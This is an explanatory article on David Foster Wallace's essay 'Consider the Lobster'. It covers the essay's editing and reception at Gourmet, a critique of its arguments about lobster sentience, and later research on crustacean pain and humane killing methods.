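# "Consider the Lobster": David Foster Wallace on boiling a possibly sentient animal for pleasure

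## What is "Consider the Lobster", and how was it received in 2004?

*Consider the Lobster* (2004) is an essay by the American novelist David Foster Wallace (1962–2008). The food magazine *Gourmet* had asked him for a report on the Maine Lobster Festival, a summer fair on the New England coast, and printed it in its August 2004 issue. About halfway through, the report turns to the questions of whether lobsters suffer when cooks boil them alive, and whether people may do this because lobsters taste good. Wallace included a slightly different version as the title essay of a 2005 collection. Philosophers who write about animals have since used the essay to introduce the more general problem of how to treat a creature when nobody can be sure that it feels anything.

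### The assignment

*Gourmet*, on sale since 1941, was billed as "The Magazine of Good Living". Its editor-in-chief, Ruth Reichl, had wanted Wallace to write for it for some time. He was known for the long novel *Infinite Jest* (1996) and for comic reportage, including an account of a luxury cruise. The magazine had struggled to find a subject he would take on, Reichl later told the food radio programme Milk Street (2019), but he eventually agreed to cover the festival.

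The 56th Maine Lobster Festival ran from 30 July to 3 August 2003 in Rockland, an old fishing town on Penobscot Bay, and more than 80,000 people paid to get in. Wallace went with his girlfriend and his parents. By his account, visitors ate over 25,000 pounds of lobster in the main tent. The standard supper was a pound-and-a-quarter lobster, so if all of them were that size, visitors ate about 20,000. The lobsters came off the boats alive, were kept in clear tanks, and were cooked in full public view in what the organisers billed as the World's Largest Lobster Cooker, which takes more than 100 at a time.

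### From the fairground to the kettle

The essay's first few pages are the funny travel piece that the magazine had presumably hoped for. Wallace complains about the Styrofoam trays and the shortage of napkins, sits through the final of the Maine Sea Goddess pageant, and decides that the festival is a middling county fair with a culinary theme. He explains that lobsters are crustaceans, distantly related to insects. Lobster was food for the poor until some time in the 1800s, he writes, and was so plentiful that storms littered the Boston shore with it and people ground it up for fertiliser. Now it is a luxury, the seafood counterpart of steak.

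Wallace then gives usable cooking instructions: two and a half quarts of water for each lobster, ten minutes of simmering for the first pound and three more for each pound after that, then a tug on an antenna to see whether it comes away. He adds that the lobster is alive when it goes in, which most recipes leave out because everybody knows it. He waits until the reader has imagined boiling one before he asks whether it is all right "to boil a sentient creature alive just for our gustatory pleasure". He immediately asks more questions, including whether the first is merely sentimental and what "all right" could mean here.

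The rest of the essay is about these questions. A man from the car-rental firm assures Wallace that lobsters lack the part of the brain that feels pain, and a quiz in the festival programme contains much the same claim in more scientific language. Wallace rejects both claims. He discusses lobsters' nerves, behaviour and preferences, but readers tend to remember his description of cooking one at home. A lobster that was sluggish on the way home becomes active over the steam and may hook its claws on the rim of the kettle. Once it is in the water, the lid rattles, and some cooks take a timer into another room and wait there.

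Wallace doesn't reach a verdict, and he never tells anyone to stop eating lobster. He admits that he eats meat and wants to keep eating it, that this gives him a selfish interest in believing that animals matter less than people, and that he has found no ethical system in which he could defend that belief. He asks the readers of *Gourmet* how they deal with the issue and whether, if they refuse to think about it, that refusal is itself the result of thinking. He then stops, saying that there are limits to what people can ask of one another.

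Some admirers attribute to Wallace a verdict he did not give in the essay. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA)'s *A Remembrance*, a tribute published nine years after his death, credits him with debunking the industry's claim that crustaceans feel no pain, and repeats his remark that lobsters may be even more vulnerable to pain than other animals. In the essay, that remark is one of two possibilities. The other is that a lobster's pain may be so unlike a mammal's that it can hardly be called pain, and Wallace admits that this thought cheers him up.

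The title comes from *Consider the Oyster*, a 1941 book by the American food writer M. F. K. Fisher. In *The Lobster Considered*, the philosopher Robert C. Jones (2014) remarks that Fisher's invitation was culinary, while Wallace's soon became moral. Fisher gives the oyster a connoisseur's attention. Wallace ends by asking his readers why that kind of attention should stop at flavour, so the borrowed title is part of his argument.

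### Sentience, nociception, suffering, moral patients

*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A lobster is sentient if being in the pot can feel bad to it. Wallace therefore assumes a good part of what is in dispute when he asks about boiling "a sentient creature", and he spends much of the essay's second half reexamining that assumption.

*Nociception* is the nervous system's detection of actual or possible bodily damage, and it can occur without any felt pain. Wallace's example is a hand on a hot stove, which jerks away before the person is aware of anything because the spinal cord triggers the movement. A lobster might thrash in boiling water in the same way, with its receptors and muscles responding but no feeling of pain.

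*Suffering* means experiencing something as unpleasant and wanting it to stop. Even people can feel pain without suffering. Wallace mentions lobotomy patients who report that they feel pain but do not mind it, and Jones cites a rare condition called pain asymbolia, in which pain loses its painfulness. A lobster in that state would feel the heat without minding it, while one that suffers would push at the lid because it wants to get out.

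A *moral patient* is a being that can be wronged and whose interests count for its own sake. A kettle is not one, since a guest who dents it may wrong its owner but not the kettle. If the lobster is a moral patient, then a cook who boils it without good reason wrongs the lobster. Jones distinguishes *moral considerability*, which is whether a being counts at all, from *moral significance*, which is how much it counts. Someone may accept that lobsters count and still hold that they count for far less than a chimpanzee or a child. That view would not settle Wallace's question because, as he says in his final footnote, the animal's life is weighed only against a person's taste for one kind of protein.

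### The editing and the two texts

Reichl has described the editing several times. The fullest of her short accounts is in a Q&A on the food forum eGullet, where Chris Amirault asked her what people in the office had said about the piece. She said Wallace at one point wanted to withdraw it because she wanted to tone down the material favourable to PETA. For a while she thought it would be insane to publish the piece, but Jocelyn Zuckerman, who was editing it, kept coming into her office to insist that it would be insane not to. They eventually agreed that Wallace could mention the toning-down in a footnote.

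In the magazine's footnote, Wallace describes a PETA video about meat production that he found credible and deeply upsetting, and explains that the video's title is missing because of an "elaborate editorial compromise". He does not say who wanted what. But he published the footnote in 2004 with the magazine's consent, so the core of Reichl's story does not depend on her memory alone.

The Awl's *Ruth Reichl On David Foster Wallace's "Consider The Lobster"* quotes Reichl as saying that she and Wallace had a huge fight over the editing and fought even about the title. The Washington Free Beacon's *Ruth Reichl's 'Save Me the Plums'*, a review of her memoir, recounts that an editor complained Wallace was arguing over every comma, and that Reichl advised giving way on the small things. She did not give way over a reference to Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor who experimented on prisoners.

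In the 2005 book Wallace reversed both cuts. He named the video, *Meet Your Meat*, which does little more than help a curious reader find it. He also restored a harsher comparison. In the magazine he asks whether future generations will see present-day farming and eating much as people now see Nero's entertainments or "Aztec sacrifices". In the book, "Aztec sacrifices" becomes "Mengele's experiments", the wording Jones uses as an epigraph. This change matters more, though the logic is the same in both versions. Wallace picks a practice that his readers find monstrous, says that the comparison strikes him as extreme, and then asks himself why it does. But Aztec sacrifice is remote enough for a subscriber to a food magazine to take calmly. Many people regard any comparison between farm animals and the victims of the Nazis as an insult to the victims, and a reader who feels that way may never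 get as far as Wallace's second thoughts.

Reichl's recollections of how the business side reacted are hard to reconcile. She told the Columbia Journalism Review that a publisher looked at the piece and thought it "really cool", but she told Flipboard that she fought with her publishers over whether to run it. Both may be true, if she had different people in mind. The Awl adds that advertisers fled, but does not name any. Her one stated regret, from the eGullet session, was that she had kept the artwork mild to avoid offending people. The staff agreed afterwards that they had "wimped out".

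### The first readers

Fanatic Cook's *David Foster Wallace Considers the Lobster* (2004), a subscriber's blog post, records that Reichl introduced the essay in the August issue as hilarious and thought-provoking but conceded that it was also "very uncomfortable". By 5 August a short trade notice, Quill and Quire's *Deconstructing the lobster* (2004), was reporting a fair amount of chatter and pointing to a *Boston Globe* column by Alex Beam on the tug-of-war behind the piece. In Maine, Jerry Fraser (2004) wrote in the *Portland Phoenix* that Wallace had very few nice things to say about the festival. Fraser also mentioned the state's referendum on bear baiting that November, so cruelty to animals was already being debated there.

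The angriest reply in print came from Trevor Corson, who had worked for two years on a Maine lobster boat and had just published *The Secret Life of Lobsters*. In a September interview with Salon, *Kinky sex secrets of the lobster* (2004), he called Wallace a snob who had got almost everything wrong. He corrected Wallace's description of lobstering as a warm-weather business from experience, remembering half the catch coming up in foul autumn weather and many freezing days on the water after that. But he was careless in quoting Wallace. The sentence about the parade floats that he offered as Wallace's "exact words" does not appear in the magazine, although a footnote there does call the parade cheesy and boring.

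Corson's main objection was that the essay was a "misallocation of moral concern." People worry about lobsters, he argued, because they see them go into the pot, while the cattle and chickens they never see fare much worse. Wallace had said something close to this. One footnote grants that eating lobster at least does not depend on factory farms, and another describes how the poultry industry cuts hens' beaks without anaesthetic. Corson's point counts against anyone who gives up lobster but keeps eating cheap chicken. It does not show that boiling lobsters is acceptable, since a practice can be wrong even if others are worse.

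The animal advocate Erik Marcus (2004), in *David Foster Wallace, Foodies, and Lobster*, called the essay "a Very Big Deal", mostly because of where it appeared. Arguments against eating animals usually reach people who already half agree with them, but this one ran in a magazine that depended on recipes and food advertising. According to Marcus, its core readers sought out veal and suckling pig, the foods that cause the most suffering per mouthful. He compared sending such an article to *Gourmet* with driving a truck bomb up to its offices, and he expected many cancelled subscriptions. He guessed that the magazine printed the essay because Wallace's contract required it to pay him either way, and rejecting a fine article would have left the editor with nothing for her money. He half took this back at the end of his piece, and Reichl's account of Zuckerman's lobbying suggests that the magazine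 chose the essay on its merits.

Reichl had feared the same, but in 2019 she told Milk Street that she remembered only two cancellations, against hundreds and hundreds of letters applauding the decision to publish. She was speaking from memory fifteen years later, and the letters that *Gourmet* printed in October 2004 give a less favorable impression. Nieman Storyboard's *Why's This So Good?* quotes several of them. One reader demanded to know whether the magazine's purpose was to make her feel uncomfortable about her food. Eileen O'Farrell of Healdsburg, California, found the footnotes infantile and thought the protesters had taken Wallace in. Karen Kaplan of Huntington, New York, wrote that trying to finish the article had taught her how a lobster feels in the pot. But Eric Henderson of Morgantown, West Virginia, called it one of the most entertaining and honest articles he had read in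 ten years, and Charles Warner of Memphis wanted its description of the American tourist posted over the exits of international airports.

The printed letters are a poor guide to how many readers disliked the essay, however. Reichl told the eGullet forum that a letters page is only good when it is full of negative feedback, and that she chose letters accordingly. They are better evidence of what readers objected to. The complaints that Nieman Storyboard quotes are about the discomfort the essay caused, its length, its footnotes and Wallace's gullibility. None of them argues that it is all right to boil a lobster alive. Wallace had written that few readers of a culinary monthly would want to be asked about the morality of their eating habits, and he was right about these letter writers at least.

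The essay reached readers outside *Gourmet* when Susan Orlean included it in *The Best American Essays* for 2005. *Still Considering the Lobster*, a post on Jason Kottke's weblog, reproduces a letter from the magazine's December 2008 issue by Janice Blake of Milton, Massachusetts, a subscriber since 1973 who had only just got round to the August 2004 issue. She remembered well the "spate of letters" that the essay had provoked. After reading it, she decided to write and thank Wallace, which is how she learned that he had died.

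## How does Wallace argue, and where is the argument weak?

Wallace says that he is confused, not arguing a case, and he scatters his reasons over the main text and the footnotes. Put in order, the reasoning in *Consider the Lobster* runs roughly like this:

1. Lobsters have no cerebral cortex, but this does not show that they feel no pain, because older parts of the nervous system handle the reception of pain.
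2. Ethicists judge whether a creature can suffer by its neural equipment and its behaviour, and on both counts the lobster looks like a creature that can.
3. Lobsters seem to lack natural opioids, the body's own painkillers. This could mean that they suffer more than mammals do, or that they hardly suffer at all.
4. The decisive sign of suffering may be the ability to form preferences, and lobsters have preferences.
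5. Anyone who boils them for pleasure therefore relies on the belief that animals matter much less than people. Wallace finds this belief convenient and cannot defend it.

The natural next step would be that people should stop boiling lobsters, and Wallace does not take it.

### The missing cortex

According to the quiz in the festival programme, the cortex gives humans the experience of pain and lobsters have no cortex. The implication is that lobsters don't feel pain. Wallace replies that the cortex handles reason, language and other higher faculties, while the brain stem and thalamus handle the reception of pain. He then concedes that the cortex plays a part in suffering.

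This concession undoes nearly all of Wallace's argument against the quiz. The quiz was about the experience of pain, and the moral question is about suffering, so nobody at the festival needed to deny that a lobster's nerves detect damage. The hot stove example weakens his argument further, because the lobster industry would like the thrashing in the kettle to be a reflex without feeling. In Jones's own account of human pain, the receptors set off a reflex through the spinal cord, and the unpleasant feeling begins only when the signal reaches the neocortex, which is closer to the quiz's position than to Wallace's.

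Wallace could have given a better reply. The argument in the quiz depends on the assumption that if the cortex produces pain in people, no other organ can produce it in any animal. But people also need their cortex to see, and lobsters see without one, if not very well. Jones adds that pain is useful to an animal and probably very old, so it would be surprising if humans were the only animals to feel it. None of this proves that lobsters feel pain, but it defeats the quiz's argument that they can't.

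### Nerves and behaviour

Wallace explains in a footnote why the capacity to suffer matters, and borrows the explanation from the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975, though Wallace gives 1974) he calls more or less the bible of the animal-rights movement. Singer argues that a stone has no interest in not being kicked along the road, because it cannot suffer, while a mouse does, because it will. The example shows where moral concern begins, but everybody already agrees about stones and mice. Wallace needs his two criteria, neural equipment and behaviour, to judge whether a lobster can suffer.

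The lobster has nociceptors, and it thrashes and rattles the lid during the 35 to 45 seconds that boiling water takes to kill it. Wallace thinks it takes "a lot of intellectual gymnastics" not to see this as pain behaviour. The behaviour resembles that of a person in pain, but it is harder to tell whether the lobster feels pain too. Wallace makes this harder still by calling pain a totally subjective experience that only the sufferer can access directly. If that were the whole truth, neither the lobster's anatomy nor its behaviour could be evidence that it feels pain. Jones thinks Wallace assumes this view of pain too quickly. If pain is physical, others could in principle observe it, so it would be odd for it to stay wholly private.

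The literary scholar Martin Paul Eve, in *Preferential Consideration* (2017), describes Wallace's reliance on outward signs as broadly behaviourist, and says that Wallace acknowledges this. The label doesn't fit, because Wallace treats the thrashing as a sign of something the lobster feels. He mentions behaviourist psychology only as the modern support for the opposite view, that animals have no feelings, only "behaviors".

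### The missing painkillers

Lobsters' supposed lack of opioids fits two opposite conclusions equally well, so it supports neither. The lack is also in doubt, since Jones says arthropods do have opioid receptors and takes them as a sign of pain.

Wallace's own description of the kettle counts against his comparison of lobsters with lobotomy patients, who feel pain without minding it. A lobster in that state should stay fairly quiet in the pot, but his hooks its claws over the rim and rattles the lid. This is some evidence against pain without distress, though not against a reflex without any feeling, which could cause the same behavior. Wallace adds that lobsters also lack frontal lobes, but this gives the comparison little support. The surgeon damaged something the patient's distress depended on, and nobody knows what a lobster's distress would depend on.

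### Preference

Wallace gets little from the anatomy, so he returns to the lobster's behaviour as it is cooked, which looks to him like the expression of a preference. He suggests that the ability to form preferences may be the decisive criterion for real suffering. To explain the connection, he gives the example of certain kinds of worm that, when cut in half, keep crawling about as if nothing had happened. He argues that when people say such a worm is not suffering, they mean that it shows no sign of knowing that anything bad has happened or of wishing that it hadn't.

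The trouble is that the worm illustrates the wrong half of the connection. It suggests this much:

no preference → no suffering

In other words, whatever suffers has preferences. To get from a lobster's preferences to its suffering, Wallace needs the converse:

preference → suffering

The worm is no evidence for that, just as the fact that all birds have two legs is no evidence that everything with two legs is a bird.

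Wallace's examples don't show that lobsters suffer. Lobsters can detect a change of a degree or two in water temperature, and they migrate, sometimes more than 100 miles in a year, partly to find the temperatures they like best. In a brightly lit tank they gather in the darkest part. They also seem to dislike crowding, since they attack one another in tanks unless their claws are banded. But a thermostat also responds to a change of a degree or two and runs the heating until the room reaches the set temperature, and nobody thinks it suffers when the room is cold. Some bacteria swim towards warmth by changing direction less often while the water is getting warmer, and they have no nerve cells.

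"Preference" can mean moving towards some conditions and away from others. Lobsters have preferences in this sense, but so do bacteria, so having them is no sign of suffering. The word can also mean feeling a want, which may well be a sign of suffering, but no one has shown that a lobster in a dark corner feels one. Wallace commits to this second meaning when he writes that interests are strong and legitimate preferences, which "obviously require some degree of consciousness", so he can't identify a preference just by watching lobsters in a tank.

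Wallace knew about the problem. In a footnote to the sentence about temperature, he lets an opponent object that "like best" is only a metaphor, that the lobster keeps to its favourite temperature by unconscious instinct, and that its thrashing is a reflex, like a knee jerk. He does not answer the objection. He says that there are counterarguments and rebuttals to those, and that the debate is so inconclusive that the decision in the kitchen comes down to individual conscience. This is a weak point in the essay, and a slightly odd one, because he had introduced PETA as people who think that boiling lobsters is *not* just a matter of individual conscience. He also writes in the main text that at the stove it is hard to deny that the lobster is in pain, but this may describe the cook's reaction without being much evidence of what the lobster feels.

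Eve objects that "preference" implies something deliberate, whereas a response to pain is clearly a reflex. But Wallace and his imaginary opponent disagree about whether it is only a reflex. A better test would look for behaviour that a thermostat could not match, such as giving up something valuable to avoid a harm, or learning to stay away from the place where it occurred. Jones cites experiments that look for such behaviour in crabs. Wallace was probably right to look for preferences, but he picked examples that were too simple.

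Critics have also discussed Wallace's choice of the word "preference". Eve hears an echo of Herman Melville's "Bartleby, the Scrivener", in which a clerk answers every request by saying that he would prefer not to. Wallace's own explanation is that "preference" means roughly the same as Singer's "interest" but sounds more personal, which suits a question about a creature's personal experience. In *Animality Beyond Humanism in David Foster Wallace’s Consider the Lobster*, Tavasoli criticizes Eve for overlooking this explanation and reads it as an attempt to get beyond Singer. Tavasoli argues that the attempt fails because Wallace still rests his case on suffering. That seems right, since the new word changes the tone but the argument still depends on Singer's test of whether the lobster can suffer.

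### The convenient belief

Wallace compares modern farming with the cruelties of the past to find out what he believes about animals. Eve, who works from the book version with its reference to Mengele, takes this as a comparison with the Holocaust. He finds more of it in the description of the festival, where boats unload lobsters into tanks and a cooker can "process" 100 at a time, though "unload" and "tank" are ordinary words on a fishing dock. Eve rightly points out that the Nazis killed people to be rid of them, while the meat trade does not kill animals to eradicate them. But the comparison is not a premise of Wallace's argument, and a reader who rejects it on the grounds that animals matter less than people is relying on the belief Wallace wants to examine.

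Wallace's admission that the belief suits him does not count against its truth. A tenant who hopes the landlord has got the rent wrong has a selfish motive, but may still be right. The admission does undermine Wallace's confidence that the belief is obvious. He has already noticed self-interest affecting his thinking once, when his mood rose at the thought that what a lobster feels might not really be pain. People with such a motive should check their reasons more carefully than usual. So should campaigners with a cause, and Wallace says that self-interest or ideology often informs the arguments on both sides.

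His other admission, that he has found no ethical system in which the belief is defensible, sounds more damaging, but he doesn't test any defence in print, and at least one was available. Jones notes that Singer himself allows that anticipation, detailed memory and self-awareness may give a being more moral weight than sentience alone. On that view, a person can easily matter more than a lobster.

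This defence would not help the diner, because in his final footnote Wallace weighs the lobster's life only against a human taste, and adds that people can eat well without eating animals. Even someone who thinks a lobster matters a thousand times less than a person would still have to explain why its life matters less than the extra pleasure of eating lobster instead of a good plate of pasta. This is the best step in the essay, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone's beliefs are convenient. Tavasoli objects that, on a utilitarian view, the pleasure of a large festival crowd gives the killing some legitimacy. But a larger crowd also needs more lobsters, and the only pleasure that counts is what the diners would lose by eating something else.

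### Boiling, killing and eating

In the final footnote, Wallace also shifts from boiling a lobster alive to the value of its life, which is at stake however the cook kills it. His closing questions to the readers of *Gourmet* are about eating meat of any kind. A person could object to boiling lobsters alive without objecting to killing them another way or to eating meat.

If boiling a lobster alive is wrong, it is wrong because it hurts, so a painless method would meet the objection. Wallace considers the alternatives and doesn't find one. A knife between the eyes disables only one of several nerve clusters, the case for slow heating rests on a false analogy with frogs, and microwaving or cutting up a live lobster is worse. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *death aquatic* (2010), a blog post on practical ethics, mentions electricity, which Wallace leaves out and which is apparently the best method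 researchers have studied. Restaurants can buy a device for this, the Crustastun, for £2,500. If the device works, restaurants that use it can answer Wallace's first question, about whether it is right to boil lobsters alive for pleasure.

The owner still has no answer to someone who thinks the killing itself is wrong. Jewcy's *Butter Dead and Red* points out that Wallace never says whether the wrong lies in the pain or the killing, and infers that he must mean the pain, since otherwise his discussion of neurology would be irrelevant. The review also complains that Wallace never mentions that animals eat one another, often in ways worse than boiling, but it also gives the reply that only people can think about the suffering they cause.

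Whether a painless death wrongs a lobster depends on what the lobster loses by dying. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post calls it strange that diners care more about how a lobster is treated than about its death, when the lobster would presumably care more about its death. But the lobster might not, because an animal that lived wholly in the present could have an interest in avoiding pain and none in being alive tomorrow. Wallace doesn't address this, although he needs to once he counts the animal's life as well as its pain.

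In *My Taste Versus Your Hurt*, Stevan Harnad accuses Wallace of raising the question of whether to eat animals at all and avoiding the obvious answer. Harnad writes that killing and eating lobsters, fish, chickens, pigs or cows is horribly cruel and quite unnecessary for human health. He thinks Wallace held back because he didn't want to preach, was writing for *Gourmet*, and wanted to go on eating what he liked. Wallace more or less admits all three, and none of them is a reason to doubt the answer. But Harnad's slogan, "my taste versus your hurt", fits boiling animals alive much better than it fits eating them in general. It also assumes that lobsters can be hurt. Harnad asks readers to imagine a cotton-picking festival in 1850s Georgia, with slaves whipped into the fields as an attraction, but nobody has to establish that slaves can suffer.

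The writer Ron Currie is kinder about Wallace's silence. Looking back after twenty years in *The Grotesque Cruelty of Human Nature*, he calls it a tactic that gives readers room to conclude, with Wallace, that boiling something alive is not all right, which Currie thinks is probably just common sense. Eve sees only a stalemate, an essay that would itself "prefer not to" decide. Currie and Harnad both find the answer obvious, but Currie's answer rules out a way of cooking, while Harnad's rules out most of what restaurants serve. The essay supports Currie's answer much more strongly. Wallace may have been as confused about eating meat as he said he was.

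### Jones's two premises

Jones accepts Wallace's challenge and offers what he calls "a little argument":

1. A being that has the capacity for pain and suffering is morally considerable.
2. Lobsters have this capacity.
3. Therefore, lobsters are morally considerable.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is a claim about value and the second is a claim about fact. Jones can support the first with theories that make the capacity for experience central, though they otherwise disagree. Singer's utilitarianism admits any sentient being to the moral community, and the rights theorist Tom Regan asks whether a being is the subject of a life, with experiences of its own.

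This argument is much tidier than Wallace's and doesn't depend on preferences or anybody's motives, but its conclusion is smaller. Jones borrows an image from the philosopher Lori Gruen, in which morally considerable beings show up on a radar screen and the strength of each signal is the being's moral significance. He argues only that lobsters belong on the screen. Somebody could agree and go on boiling them because the signal is faint, and Jones admits that nothing in his chapter would discourage Wallace's belief that animals matter less than people. To show that boiling lobsters is wrong, he would have to add a third premise, something like Wallace's final footnote, that a taste for one kind of food does not outweigh what the lobster goes through. The number of lobsters might matter too. Jones estimates, from the weight of the world catch, that people catch about 200 million a year.

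Jones answers three objections. One is that the test should be something other than pain, such as empathy or the ability to return a favour. He replies that he does not make pain the only test. The capacity to feel pain is enough for a being to count morally, but other capacities may also be enough, or may help to settle how much each being counts. His example is a man who sets fire to stray cats for fun. Jones says that anyone who sees no moral reason at all in the cat's suffering is "a moral monster". The insult is not an argument, but the example does support his premise. Part of what disgusts us is the man's enjoyment, but we would hardly mind if he enjoyed burning a toy cat, so the suffering must account for most of our disgust, and the premise looks safe.

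Jones answers the charge of anthropomorphism by distinguishing two ways of using human terms. The first is to use them where a better explanation does without them, as when someone says that a computer won't start because it is angry. The second is to use them because no other terms can describe an animal's mental life. Jones puts talk of the lobster's pain in the second group, and accuses his critics of assuming that pain is uniquely human. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle which group the lobster belongs in. Wallace's imaginary opponent thinks that reflexes explain the thrashing, and only evidence about lobsters could show that he is wrong.

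The last objection is that nobody can know what a lobster feels. Jones agrees if knowing means being certain, but then nobody knows that other people feel pain either. He claims only that, given what we know of anatomy and behaviour, it looks as if lobsters feel pain and bricks don't. This answers the general sceptic, but it is less effective against someone who accepts that dogs feel pain and doubts that lobsters do. For that person, the relevant comparison is with a bacterium, not a brick. Jones also says that such inferences are more reliable the closer an animal is to us physiologically, and lobsters are very different from us. He considers one critic of this kind, who suggests that a drug might quieten a crustacean by blocking its nerves even if it was never in pain. Jones concedes that the evidence is "not knockdown" but calls it solid, and settles for the more modest claim that it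 is strong enough for people to err on the side of caution.

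## Has later research borne Wallace out, and what has the law done?

Wallace had little research to go on. In *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare of Crustaceans* (2025), the biologist Robert Elwood dates the first experiment to test whether a decapod might feel pain to 2008, four years after the essay. Decapods include lobsters, crabs, crayfish, prawns and shrimps. Elwood, who ran many of the later experiments with colleagues at Queen's University Belfast, calls the essay thoughtful and influential. Very few of the experiments on decapod pain used lobsters. Some used crayfish and Norway lobsters (sold as langoustines or scampi), which are close relatives of the lobster Wallace wrote about. Crabs are more distant relatives and prawns more distant still, so results from them are weaker evidence about lobsters.

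### Nociceptors and opioids

Wallace says that lobsters have nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage. He was probably right, but the direct evidence came later and is still thin. As late as 2021, Conte and colleagues wrote in *Humane Slaughter of Edible Decapod Crustaceans* that researchers had mostly inferred decapod nociceptors from behaviour and from receptors on the body surface.

Nerve recordings have had mixed results. Puri and Faulkes (2010), in *Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?*, put concentrated acid and alkali on the antennae of red swamp crayfish and found no nerve cells that reliably responded. In *Can crayfish take the heat?* (2015), they tested cold, heat and the compounds that make chillies and mustard burn. The crayfish responded only to the heat. At 60°C, the nerve in a detached antennule fired, and live crayfish tried to escape the hot soldering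 iron or hold it away from themselves. This result is the most relevant to Wallace's question about boiling water, and crayfish are close relatives of lobsters.

His claim that lobsters lack natural opioids has held up less well. Casares and colleagues reported in 2005 that the nervous tissue of the American lobster contains morphine. Wallace could have known of two experiments from the 1980s, one on mantis shrimps and another, in 1988, on a South American crab. In both, morphine made the animals react less to electric shocks, with larger doses having a larger effect. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, reversed the effect. This looked like pain relief, and reviewers used it as evidence that crustaceans feel pain.

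Later work undermined that interpretation. Morphine also made the crab react less to an alarming sight, which presumably didn't hurt. So in 2011 Stuart Barr and Elwood gave morphine to shore crabs and put them in a bright tank with a dark shelter where some of them got a shock. If the drug dulled pain, the drugged crabs should have entered the shelter more readily than the others. Instead they could not or would not walk. After recovering, they avoided the shocks as much as undrugged crabs did. In a second test, morphine did nothing to stop crabs from rubbing or shedding a leg injected with acid.

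Crabs must therefore have something for morphine to act on, but the drug doesn't seem to relieve pain in them. Elwood admits that this would weaken the case for pain a little if every animal that feels pain had to control it with opioids. He sees no reason to assume that, and points out that steroids reduce a snail's reaction to heat. Wallace seems to have been wrong about the chemistry, so it doesn't support either of the two opposite conclusions he drew from it.

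### Water, knives and electricity

Wallace's figure of 35 to 45 seconds for death in boiling water is hard to confirm. Lauridsen and Alstrup (2024), whose measurements Elwood reports, boiled decapods that were already dead and timed how long heat took to reach the nerve centre in the head. Starting from 10°C, an edible crab took 161 seconds to reach 26°C, the temperature at which they presumed a live one would lose sensibility. A Baltic prawn took 8.8 seconds. A lobster is narrower than a crab, so it may well fall in between, and Wallace's figure is possible. The campaign group Species Unite, in *No Animal Deserves to Be Boiled Alive*, says the violent struggling alone lasts about two minutes, but doesn't say who observed it.

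Wallace was right about the knife, because a decapod's nerve clusters form a chain that runs from the eyestalks to the tail. Splitting the whole lobster lengthwise works better. A 2021 review for the British government found that a competent person can do this in ten seconds or less, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026). Commercial practice can be much worse than either the knife or boiling. Elwood describes processors who pull off a live lobster's claws, cut off its legs and impale it to get at the tail meat. The lobster remains alive for minutes afterward.

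Electricity appears to be the best method, as the Oxford blog post suggested. Two barristers, Charlotte and Simon Buckhaven, thought of the Crustastun, an electric stunner that Bristol University developed in 2009. Neil and colleagues (2022) recorded from the nerves of brown crabs during stunning, and the activity stopped almost at once. Ten seconds of current killed the crabs, and their blood lactate, which rises under stress, did not increase. The device therefore works on crabs, and lobsters are probably similar.

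### Shells and shelters

A thermostat could match Wallace's examples of preference. Elwood's group looked for behaviour that a reflex could not explain. Unlike a reflex, a decision should depend on what else the animal wants and what it stands to lose.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. Mirjam Appel and Elwood (2009) shocked crabs on the abdomen through their shells, slowly raising the voltage. The crabs first flinched at about the same voltage in both kinds of shell, which looks like a reflex. But they abandoned the less attractive kind at a lower voltage than the preferred kind. In another experiment, Elwood and Appel offered crabs a new shell 20 seconds after the last shock. Shocked crabs went to it sooner than unshocked ones, spent less time inspecting it and were more likely to move in. A follow-up found some of this haste a day later. In 2016,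 Barry Magee and Elwood added the smell of a predator to the water, and fewer crabs left their shells.

Magee and Elwood (2013) tested whether crabs learn to avoid a harmful place. They put 90 shore crabs, one at a time, into a brightly lit tank with a dark shelter at each end. Shore crabs avoid bright light and soon hide. Each crab had ten two-minute trials, and one of the shelters gave it shocks. On the second trial, most crabs returned to the shelter they had chosen first, even if it had shocked them. On the third, crabs that had just been shocked were more likely to switch, so two shocks were enough to overcome their original choice.

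In *No discrimination shock avoidance with sequential presentation of stimuli* (2016), Magee and Elwood used a partition so that crabs could reach only one shelter at a time, and this time the crabs never learned which one to avoid. But as the trials went on, more of them left the shelter that shocked them, and they left it faster. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* (2024), Barr and Elwood varied both the shock and the lighting. After fifteen trials, crabs were more likely to enter the shelter when the light was bright and the shock was weak.

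These are much better examples of preference than a lobster sitting in the dark corner of a tank. At least for crabs, they answer the opponent in Wallace's footnote, who thought that it was all reflex. But they don't show that the crabs felt anything. A robot vacuum cleaner can stop cleaning an unfinished floor when its battery is low, and few people think it suffers. Elwood himself says only that the results are "consistent with" pain, and that nobody will ever prove it.

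Some of the best evidence on whether lobsters are sentient comes from crayfish. Fossat and colleagues (2014) gave crayfish repeated shocks and then put them in a cross-shaped maze with two lit arms and two dark ones. The shocked crayfish avoided the lit arms more than unshocked crayfish did, and a drug that relieves anxiety in people reduced the difference. In another laboratory, marbled crayfish gave up a favourite arm of a maze after one shock there, and after three shocks they stayed away for 48 hours.

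### The prawns that groomed and the crayfish that didn't

Elwood begins his history with a 2008 experiment that is also the most disputed. Barr and colleagues brushed one antenna of each of 144 glass prawns with either water or benzocaine, a local anaesthetic. Five minutes later they treated the same antenna with acetic acid, sodium hydroxide or water, or pinched it with forceps. After the acid or sodium hydroxide, the prawns rubbed that antenna against the tank and pulled it repeatedly through their small front claws. The anaesthetic reduced both behaviours. The grooming matters because it was prolonged and aimed at the treated antenna, whereas the tail flick prawns use to try to escape looks like a simple reflex.

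Puri and Faulkes tried similar chemicals on white shrimp, grass shrimp and red swamp crayfish, and saw no grooming. Elwood, one of Barr's co-authors, argues that this was not a real replication. He says Puri and Faulkes had only 17 to 24 animals in each analysis, left out the step that would have tested the anaesthetic, used unsuitable statistics, and chose hydrochloric acid, which bothers earthworms much less than acetic acid does. Most of these criticisms are fair, but both teams also used sodium hydroxide, so the choice of acid can't explain why Puri and Faulkes's animals ignored that alkali, and a vigorous reaction should show up in twenty animals.

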